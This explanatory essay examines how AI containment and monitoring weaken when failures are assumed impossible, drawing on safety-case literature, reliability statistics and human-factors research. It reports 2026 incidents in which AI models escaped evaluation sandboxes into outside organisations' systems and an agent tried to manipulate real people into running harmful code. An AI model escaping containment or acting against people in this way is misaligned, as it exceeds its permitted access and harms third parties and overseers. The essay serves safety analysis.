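# How AI safety measures weaken when a failure is treated as impossible

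## What it means to treat a failure as impossible

An AI developer tests how well a new model can attack computer systems. The model has internet access, but the test instructions state that it doesn't. The developer and the firm that built the test both believe the instructions, and nobody watches the network while the test runs.

An impossibility claim is a statement, explicit or implied by how people act, that a given failure cannot happen. "The model has no internet access" is one example. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes real cases in which a failure was treated as impossible and the company's Claude models got into the systems of outside organisations. Many impossibility claims do little damage if they turn out false, but some are load-bearing, meaning that the conclusion that a system is safe enough depends on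 them. People who accept a load-bearing claim have a reason not to test it, because checking for something that cannot happen seems a waste of effort. The check they skip may be the only thing that would have shown them the claim was false.

### Safety cases, sandboxes and layers of defence

The formal way to make such a claim is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. The system is presumed unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. The argument has to be about outcomes, so a list of the good practices a developer followed is not enough. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to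 review.

Containment means the technical limits on what an AI system can reach or change. Its usual form is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment intended to keep anything a model does inside from affecting anything outside. OpenAI describes its sandboxes as restricting what code a model can run and whether its actions can affect the outside world, with internet access turned off for some tasks. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a sandbox should have explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence. Someone who hears that a test is "sandboxed" may therefore assume it has all four mechanisms when the builders supplied only isolation.

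Released models usually come with filters that block dangerous requests and with monitoring for misuse. A safeguards-off evaluation tests a model without them, because testers want to know everything the model can do and a filter would hide some of it. The models in Anthropic's incidents kept their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring. In the tests covered by its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also gave models open internet access to match what a capable human attacker would have. Anthropic writes that running without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

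Real-time monitoring means watching a system as it runs, with the power to stop it. Reading the records afterwards is a weaker protection. In AISI's case, the unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July 2026, and the institute's general security monitoring flagged it three days later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) classes monitoring as mainly a support for detection and escalation, which reduces risk only indirectly. That seems right for a monitor that only reports. A monitor that can intervene does more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that blocks a suspicious action before it executes, ends the task and alerts a person.

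Defence in depth means arranging several protections so that if one fails, the others still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. The benefit depends on the protections failing independently. Suppose that each of three layers fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If a single mistake causes every failure and disables all three layers, the figure is one in ten, the same as for one layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the question of whether the main AI safety techniques fail independently or together.

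A false belief that a failure is impossible can weaken several safeguards at once. If people believe a machine has no network connection, they have a reason to leave both its configuration unverified and the network unmonitored. After its incidents, Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

### Four grounds for saying "this cannot happen"

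People tend to call a failure impossible for one of four reasons: the builders designed the system to prevent it, the model lacks the skill to cause it, it has never happened, or another party said it couldn't happen. Different evidence would overturn each reason.

A team may treat a failure as impossible because of a system's design. For example, it may say that a model cannot leave its sandbox because the sandbox has no way out. A single way out makes this claim false, no matter who finds it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even when the design is sound, the environment that is actually running may be misconfigured, so both need testing. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to verify the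 sandbox's configuration before every evaluation, and also to have the model itself probe for weaknesses and try to escape, under close human supervision. If the model fails to get out, that supports the claim but doesn't prove it, since a later model may search better.

The safety literature calls a claim that a system lacks the skill to do something an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) phrases it as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and distinguishes it from a control argument, which claims that the system is incapable of X given the safeguards it has. An inability argument is more ambitious because it should hold even without safeguards. Evaluators can't test it directly by letting a model attack a power grid, so they choose proxy tasks, such as finding planted weaknesses in practice systems, and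 reason that a model that fails the proxy would fail at the real thing.

That reasoning can fail in several ways. The proxies may be unrepresentative, or the evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, add that the model must remain incapable as developers modify it and as users connect it to new software. The clearest disproof is a model that completes the task. No model had completed "Cooling Tower", one of two simulated networks on which AISI tested models, until a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, notes that this came just a month after the model's initial launch. A claim written in April that "current models cannot do this" would have been false by the middle of May.

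Models often do things that no model has done before, so a clean record doesn't show that a failure is impossible. Goemans and colleagues used such a record carefully in 2024. They observed that earlier language models had not led to new kinds of cyberattack, but they did not rule out that future models could, and they made monitoring for new kinds of attack part of their argument. In AISI's tests, an agent tried to manipulate real people into running harmful code, which the institute says it had never seen before.

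A single occurrence falsifies a claim of this kind, and so does the discovery that nobody could have noticed one. Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, found three incidents. In August, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, including one that showed a fourth incident, from January. For more than half a year, a clean record would have meant only that no one had looked in the right place. Even with perfect detection, a clean record proves less than it seems to. If each run independently has a 1% chance of failing, a batch of a hundred runs will have no failures more than a third of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

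Lastly, people rely on one another's assurances. A developer writes "no internet access" into a prompt, believing that the contractor who built the environment has blocked it. Anthropic attributes the open connection in its case to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, and says neither of them knew of it. Facts unrelated to the model can undermine a claim like this. The other party may never have given the assurance, may have meant something narrower by it, or may have been relying on someone else. The remedy is for the party relying on the claim to check it.

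The model is in a similar position, since the prompt is also an assurance from another party. It is hard to say how far the models in Anthropic's incidents believed the prompt. Anthropic first reported that the models had believed their targets were simulated, but later withdrew this conclusion as too strong given what the models had written. Prompts used to make a claim about the environment, and the company now recommends that they give an instruction instead ("You should not access the internet").

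These four grounds differ in where the confidence comes from. Clymer and colleagues instead group arguments by content, into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Inability matches the claim about skill, and control roughly matches the claim about design. Trustworthiness is the argument that a model could cause harm but reliably will not. As a reason for calling a failure impossible, it rests either on design (the developers trained the model to behave) or on the record (it has behaved so far). Their "deference" means trusting the judgement of credible AI advisers, which is different from taking a contractor's word.

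### Impossible, very unlikely, accepted

The nuclear industry has had to use "impossible" more strictly than people do in ordinary talk. For accident sequences that would release radioactive material in ways no reasonable measure could mitigate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asks designers to show either that the sequence is physically impossible, meaning that the laws of nature rule it out, or, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. The agency prefers demonstrations of physical impossibility but acknowledges that they are available only in very specific cases, and it rejects any demonstration that relies on active components or operator actions.

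Hardly any claims about AI containment would show that escape is impossible. A network filter, for example, works only if someone has set it up correctly and the software keeps working. A computer with no networking hardware comes closer to ruling out escape. Most claims about sandboxes are really claims that escape is very unlikely, and very unlikely events still require planning. The IAEA requires emergency planning even for accident sequences that designers have shown to be extremely unlikely, and it does not let designers skip further analysis because of a low calculated probability alone.

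Accepting a risk is also different from treating a failure as impossible. Someone who accepts a risk knows that the failure can happen and goes ahead because the benefit seems worth it. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. It writes that it had judged this trade-off acceptable for earlier generations of models, and that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Nothing in its account suggests that it thought misuse of the connection was impossible. AISI had weighed the general risk of an open connection, but it admits that it did not anticipate agents using the connection to act against real people.

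A monitor may be missing because people thought the failure impossible, because they thought it tolerable, or because they never considered it. An outsider can learn which only from their own words or the records of the time, and the records are often thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI companies often set their tolerance for risk implicitly, through policy and practice, and that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

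### Four ways protection weakens

People sometimes relax monitoring by removing a check that was already running. A safeguards-off evaluation deliberately removes filters and monitoring for the purpose of measurement, and the claim of containment makes the removal tolerable. The IAEA warns nuclear designers more generally that having many levels of defence does not justify weakening one of them by relying on the others.

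But a gap in coverage can arise without anyone relaxing a check, because the check may never have existed. Anthropic, for example, says that it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward.

People can also notice a warning and dismiss it. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

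A judgement that was reasonable at first can also stay in force after conditions have changed, as AISI's judgement about internet access did. Every check may then be working as designed, and the fault is that nobody has revisited the judgement.

Strictly speaking, only the removal of a check is relaxed monitoring. It matters which of the four each case from 2026 shows, because the repairs have little in common. Restoring a check doesn't help where there never was one. A more sensitive detector does little if reviewers already dismiss its flags, and Anthropic has responded to that problem by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An outdated judgement needs a date or an event that obliges someone to review it. A single incident can call for more than one repair. For example, AISI had an old judgement about internet access still in force and no monitor built to watch the evaluation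 as it ran.

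## How a zero estimate removes the reasons to check

Checks take money and staff time. If a team believes that a failure is impossible, it expects no benefit from checking for it, so it may be reasoning correctly from that belief when it decides not to check.

### What a monitor is worth

Suppose a team is deciding whether to watch the network during a round of testing. Let p be the chance that a model gets out during the round, and L the loss in dollars if it gets out and nobody intervenes. Let d be the chance that the monitor catches the escape in time to prevent the loss, and c the full cost of the monitor, including the cost of false alarms. Without the monitor the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the team has also spent c. The monitor pays for itself when

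p × d × L > c

Suppose L is $10 million, d is 0.5 and c is $1,000. The break-even value of p is c ÷ (d × L), or 1,000 ÷ 5,000,000, which is 1 in 5,000. A team that puts the chance of escape at 1 in 1,000 expects the monitor to save $5,000 and should buy it. At 1 in 100,000, the expected saving falls to $50 and the monitor isn't worth buying.

If p is zero, the left side is zero however good the detector is and however large the potential loss, so even a monitor that costs a dollar is a waste. An estimate of one in a billion has almost the same effect, since the monitor is then worth half a cent. A failure left off the list of risks also adds nothing to the expected loss, even if the people who drew up the list never judged it impossible and just didn't think of it.

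Animal health authorities face the same trade-off when they claim that a country's cattle are free of an infection. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the total cost of a surveillance programme as the cost of the surveillance plus the chance of missing an infection times the cost of the consequences. More sensitive surveillance usually costs more but reduces the expected cost of a missed infection. The methods they review assume that the infection is present at some low level, rather than zero, and estimate how likely the surveillance would be to miss it. Freedom from infection can't be proved absolutely, because no diagnostic test is perfect and nobody can test every animal at once.

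A zero estimate also prevents people from learning. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Someone certain that escape was impossible would therefore have to treat every alarm as false. Even a starting estimate of one in a million can rise quickly. If an alarm is a thousand times more likely when a model has escaped than when it hasn't, one alarm raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, and a second, independent alarm raises it to about 1 in 2.

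### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety argument gives the chance of failure on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*, a decision needs the chance of failure all told, including the cases in which the argument has a hidden flaw:

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound)

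Suppose a report puts the risk of failure at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure if it is. The reader's overall estimate is then (10⁻⁹ × 0.99) + (10⁻³ × 0.01), or about 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is unsound, so the estimate would still be about 10⁻⁵ if the report had put the risk at zero. Ord and colleagues likewise point out that when a report calls an event completely impossible, the event is impossible only if the argument is sound.

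Physicists met this problem when critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself. Lowering the number further would achieve nothing, and the effort would be better spent looking for errors in the argument.

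Serious errors are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe the safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, which is far larger than the estimated risk.

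The argument did turn out to have a gap. It relied on the survival of planets and stars so far as evidence of safety, but ignored that only people on a surviving planet could observe this. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the gap. The corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. So an unsound argument can have a true conclusion, and P(failure | unsound) need not be large.

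The safety argument doesn't supply that probability, which is also the hardest of the inputs to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. It is probably much higher for a sandbox than for a collider. If a network connection that everyone believes is closed is in fact open, a model that is attacking computers over the network may be able to reach somebody else's without any further fault. If the chance of failure given an unsound argument is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the argument is unsound stays at 1%, the total chance of failure is about 1 in 1,000. The $1,000 monitor is then worth $5,000. With the lower figure it was worth $50, which is less than its price.

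Extra uncertainty could as easily lower a middling risk estimate as raise it. But when the estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, and when it is exactly zero, every other value is. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can remove the chance of its own failure, but a second argument that rests on different grounds reduces the chance that both are wrong. A later safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments, so that the second would still apply if the first failed, and the third if both failed.

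### Arguing carefully for perfection

Engineers sometimes claim that a component will never fail. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain how to make that claim responsibly. They call software perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. Since the claim may be mistaken, they call the component "possibly perfect" and require the assessor to state the probability that it is imperfect.

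Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary one contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the system was allowed to fail at most 1 in every 1,000 times the reactor needs it. The secondary system is hard-wired and does far less, so an engineer might reasonably argue that it has no design faults.

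Two complex systems tend to fail together, because some situations are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking a different question about the simple system, namely whether it contains any critical fault. The answer is the same on every occasion, so the failure of the main system on a particular occasion has no bearing on it. They also assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. This gives

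P(both fail when needed) ≤ C + (A × B)

where A is the chance that the main system fails when needed and B is the chance that the backup is imperfect. C covers mistakes common to both, such as a misunderstanding of what the plant requires. With their example values of 10⁻³ for A, 10⁻² for B and 10⁻⁵ for C, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that is C, and better engineering of either system would not reduce it. UK assessors commonly refuse to accept any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, however good the evidence, because some doubt about the basic assumptions always remains.

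The conditions require a very simple component with a narrow job. It needs extensive analysis, preferably with formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. It must also pass its final tests without a single failure. If it fails even once, the claim no longer holds and the engineers must replace the whole component. There must also be a separate system, so that safety doesn't depend on the component alone. A large language model meets none of the conditions on the component itself. A small device that blocks all outgoing traffic is a better candidate, though a proof that the device works would not show that traffic has no other way out of the network.

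Littlewood and Rushby observe that a simple monitor watching a complex system is redundant if the system's safety case is sound, and that the monitor's purpose is to protect against the possibility that the safety case is flawed. A team that sets the probability of such a flaw to zero concludes that the monitor is unnecessary.

Littlewood and Rushby give an aviation example of a monitor whose warnings were discarded. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warnings unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still issuing correct commands, which never reached the pumps, so the warnings were discarded. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.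 False alarms can do serious harm, which should be counted in c. On an Airbus A300 in 1997, a monitor misclassified the violent rolling of the stalled aircraft as bad data and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays during the recovery.

### What a clean record shows

When no proof is available, people often point to a long run of tests without a failure. If each test independently has a chance p of failing, the chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is about 3/n when p is small. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. A thousand tests without a failure put the bound at about 0.3%, and further passing tests lower it but never bring it to zero.

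*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to sets of test prompts designed to draw harmful answers out of AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Such tests are still useful for more common harms. If a harm appears once in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a misleading clean result below 5%. But if it appears once in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts would all come back clean 37% of the time.

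These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and often neither is true. People tend to write test prompts in families, with small variations on one template. By Kaur's rough correction, if each family has 25 prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when a cautious assessor has only weak evidence that the tests are independent, more successes can eventually reduce confidence. This is because an unbroken run of successes is also what the assessor would see if each test merely repeated the last.

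Testing alone would take too long to show that a system almost never fails. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, an observer who knows only that software has run for t hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failing. A requirement often quoted for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see the software run that long without failing, which would take about 114,000 years. Anyone who claims such reliability after a test of feasible length is relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

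A good record for the development method adds little assurance. If an observer initially knows nothing about a method and sees it succeed in all n trials, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and said they had not meant any fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computing had made far longer tests possible. But they argued that other doubts matter more as the number of tests grows, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the procedure for judging results can recognise a failure.

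Developers still have to stop testing at some point, and *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when. After each test, the method calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The developer stops when the bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance, which has to be above zero. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary bound assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests beforehand. The method also needs a reliable way to label failures, because unrecognised failures aren't counted.

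### Silence when nobody is looking

A reader therefore needs to know how thoroughly the runs were checked for failures, as well as how many were clean. When researchers report that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly they looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

The first question can matter more than the second. Say a team has a 5% doubt about a claim that its sandbox is closed. If the claim is true, no run can fail. If it is false, 1 run in 1,000 will fail. All these figures are illustrative. Let q be the starting doubt (0.05), r the failure rate if the claim is false (0.001), n the number of runs, and s the share of failures that anyone would notice. If the claim is false, the chance of hearing nothing in n runs is (1 − r × s)ⁿ. If it is true, and there are no false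 alarms, silence is certain. By Bayes' theorem, the doubt that remains after n silent runs is

q × (1 − r × s)ⁿ ÷ [q × (1 − r × s)ⁿ + (1 − q)]

If the claim is false and the team would notice every failure (s = 1), the chance that it notices none in 1,000 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Noticing none therefore lowers the doubt about the claim from 5% to 0.0184 ÷ 0.9684, or about 1.9%. If the team would notice only 1 failure in 100, the chance that it notices none is 0.99, and the doubt falls only to about 4.95%.

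| Silent runs | Every failure noticed | 1 in 10 noticed | 1 in 100 noticed | None noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 4.5% | 4.95% | 5% |
| 10,000 | under 0.001% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 100,000 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 1.9% | 5% |

A team that notices only 1 failure in 100 needs 100 times as many runs to learn as much as a team that notices every failure, and one that isn't looking learns nothing from any number of runs. Each team has a log with no failures in it, so a team can't tell from its log which situation it is in. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed an incident, which shows that s, the probability of noticing a failure, can be below 1 even when people are looking.

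The two calculations can also reinforce each other. After a long silence, a team may lower its estimate of p and decide that the monitor is no longer worth the expense. Cutting the monitoring lowers s, which makes further silence weaker evidence that p is low. If the team still counts each quiet month as if s had not changed, its estimate of p will keep falling with little or nothing to support it.

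To break out of this, the team has to measure s. Kaur recommends running the test procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability, and counting how often the procedure brings that ability out. Developers routinely build such models, Kaur writes, but almost never report the result. Drug safety has a related rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in trials, and advise against estimating how common an effect is from spontaneous reports, which come in only when somebody notices a reaction and takes the trouble to write.

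A record of no detected failures also becomes weaker evidence as it ages. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* examines how Australia can be confident that it is free of polio. Confidence grows over successive periods without a detected case only if, in each period, the chance of detecting the virus exceeds the chance that it has arrived from abroad, and older periods count for less. In AI testing, a new model or a changed configuration corresponds to the virus arriving from abroad.

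### Failures that deserve neglect

Nobody can check everything, and money spent on a remote danger can't be spent on a likely one. If people had to attend to every danger with a conceivable mechanism and a large enough loss, they could do almost nothing. Ord and colleagues consider a version of this objection in which someone worries that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. They reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two worries cancel out. They also limit their method to very high stakes, writing that an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths deserves more study but the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't.

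The inequality leads to a similar result for ordinary losses. At a risk of 10⁻⁵, after allowing for a flawed argument, the monitor in the first example was worth $50 and cost $1,000, so the team should leave it out. The team should still buy a check that costs $20, or the $1,000 monitor if the possible loss is more than $200 million.

The formula helps less when the loss has no agreed upper limit, because even a tiny p can then justify almost any expense. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the problem hardly arises for AI, because people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny. That may answer the worry about AI as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular sandbox failure is likely, and a team with a fixed budget still has to rank possible failures against each other.

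The inputs are also guesses, and a team that wants to skip a check can choose convenient ones. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes one protection, a method that takes every starting belief consistent with the evidence, updates each one, and reports the worst result. This can be very pessimistic, but it stops an assessor from getting a reassuring answer just by starting with a reassuring belief.

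Even a rough estimate of the probability of escape lets a team update the value of a monitor when the risk changes. If a new model makes escape ten times as likely, a monitor that was worth $50 to the team is now worth $500, half its price. If the team had estimated the probability as zero, the monitor's calculated value would have stayed at zero.

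## How people and organisations stop looking

Someone whose job is to watch for a failure can still miss it because it is so rare. The calculation of what a record with no reported failures proves treated s, the share of failures that anyone would notice, as constant. When people do the noticing, s tends to fall as failures become rarer.

### Searching for rare things

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the pictures contain one.

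*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect occurs in trained radiologists and US airport screeners as well as in laboratory volunteers, who have no training and little at stake. Professionals also look for rarer things than most volunteers do. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer for every 1,000 women screened in North America. Experimenters seldom make targets that rare, because each volunteer would have to look at thousands of pictures to see a handful of targets. A game about airport security avoids this problem because it has many players. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the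 time.

A team that noticed only 27% of failures would learn much less from a clean record. In the earlier example, where a team starts with a 5% doubt about its sandbox, 1,000 silent runs would lower that doubt to 3.9% instead of 1.9%.

A policy that misses rare targets can be sensible. A searcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report a target only if the doubtful shape they see is at least (1 − p) ÷ p times as likely to appear when a target is there as when it isn't, where p is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 50% the threshold is 1. At 1% it is 99, so the searcher should leave many suspicious shapes unreported. If missing a target is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and the searcher takes that into account, the threshold returns to 1. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* attached higher rewards to some targets than to others to test whether people do this.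 Unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although prevalence still affected their performance more than reward did.

Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect comes from such a threshold. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that searchers who rarely meet a target speed up and often know at once that they have answered wrongly. They caught their mistakes when they were allowed to correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

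The right remedy depends on why searchers miss rare targets. An undo button helps if they answer too hastily, but not if their attention has wandered. Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven changes, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one change improved the detection of rare targets. It added bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. Slowing people down didn't help, which suggests that haste explains at most some of the misses.

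People who review an AI agent's work read text and code, so the 30% miss rate found with pictures of tools can't be assumed to apply to them. They probably do miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, though. Older research on vigilance, in which people watch for brief signals, also found that observers miss more of the rare ones. Someone watching an agent live is in a similar position to those observers, while someone reading transcripts afterwards is closer to a radiologist, who can look for as long as they like. A transcript reader can also go back and correct a hasty judgement, unlike a person who approves an action that takes effect immediately.

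### Near misses counted as successes

People can notice an event and still draw the wrong lesson from it. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. They argue that managers judge near misses to be successes and feel safer afterwards. They distinguish the risk a person feels from the risk a person would calculate, since someone can know the official figure and still not feel that the situation is dangerous.

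In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risky option. Because both groups had the same failure data, Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to how risky the option felt.

A near miss contains evidence of danger as well as evidence of safety. The evidence of safety is a partial defence of those participants, since by the rule of three a longer series of successes lowers the upper bound on the risk. But the evidence of danger can outweigh it. Suppose a team believes that a dangerous condition arises in 1 run in 100 and causes a loss half the time, which makes the risk 0.5% per run. In the next ten runs the condition arises three times and nothing is lost. The team may reasonably cut its estimate of how often the condition causes a loss from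 50% to 25%. But the condition now seems to arise in about 3 runs in 10, so the new estimate of the risk is 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5% per run, fifteen times the old one.

Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret them. The security writer Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reproduces the abstract of a follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimated the danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened became more careful. An incident log that records an attempted escape as "blocked, no impact" encourages the first interpretation, even if the entry is accurate.

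### Relying on the machine

People who supervise a machine have another reason to look away, because the machine is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system, and automation bias, which is following an automated aid's advice without weighing the other evidence.

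Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. In a typical experiment, a volunteer flies a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitors the engines, and the experimenters count how many of the system's failures the volunteer catches. Volunteers catch fewer when the system's reliability is constant than when it varies. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice did not eliminate it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

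A programmer who answers email while an AI agent works in another window meets the review's conditions almost exactly. So does a reviewer who sees a transcript only after an automated monitor has scored it as harmless. Adding a second reviewer may help less than it would if the two judged independently, because both have seen the same reassuring score.

A company can measure the problem by planting actions that a reviewer should reject among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer approves. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines the same technique in visual search. Planted cases let the company estimate s and also make the actions that reviewers are looking for less rare.

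### Deviance, drift and hindsight

In an organisation, one person's relaxed judgement can become the standard that others follow. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. After several earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had eroded some O-rings, although the design did not allow for erosion. They analysed the damage and concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin, and the shuttles kept flying. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis.

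The American sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). By her account, the people involved were largely following NASA's rules, and each step looked reasonable to them. If she is right, following the rules more strictly would not have saved the shuttle.

On one space shuttle flight, hot gas eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, objected that the designers had never meant the ring to erode at all. The erosion showed that something was wrong with the joint, so NASA could not use it as evidence of a safety margin.

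Before the Challenger disaster, NASA listed the booster joint among the parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and granted a waiver so that flights could continue. NASA had therefore accepted the risk rather than called the failure impossible, and protection weakened because people kept explaining the warnings away.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as moving within three boundaries. The organisation runs out of money past the first, staff have more work than they can manage past the second, and an accident happens past the third. Managers push work away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second, so together they push it towards the third. Everyone feels the costs and the workload every day, but hardly anyone can see where the accident boundary is.

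Rasmussen thought that defence in depth makes this drift harder to notice, because dropping one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. For example, if a team has three independent layers that each fail one time in ten, it has a 95% chance of getting through 50 dangerous runs without an accident. Dropping one layer raises the risk per run tenfold, but the chance of getting through all 50 is still 61%, so most teams that dropped a layer would conclude that they had never needed it.

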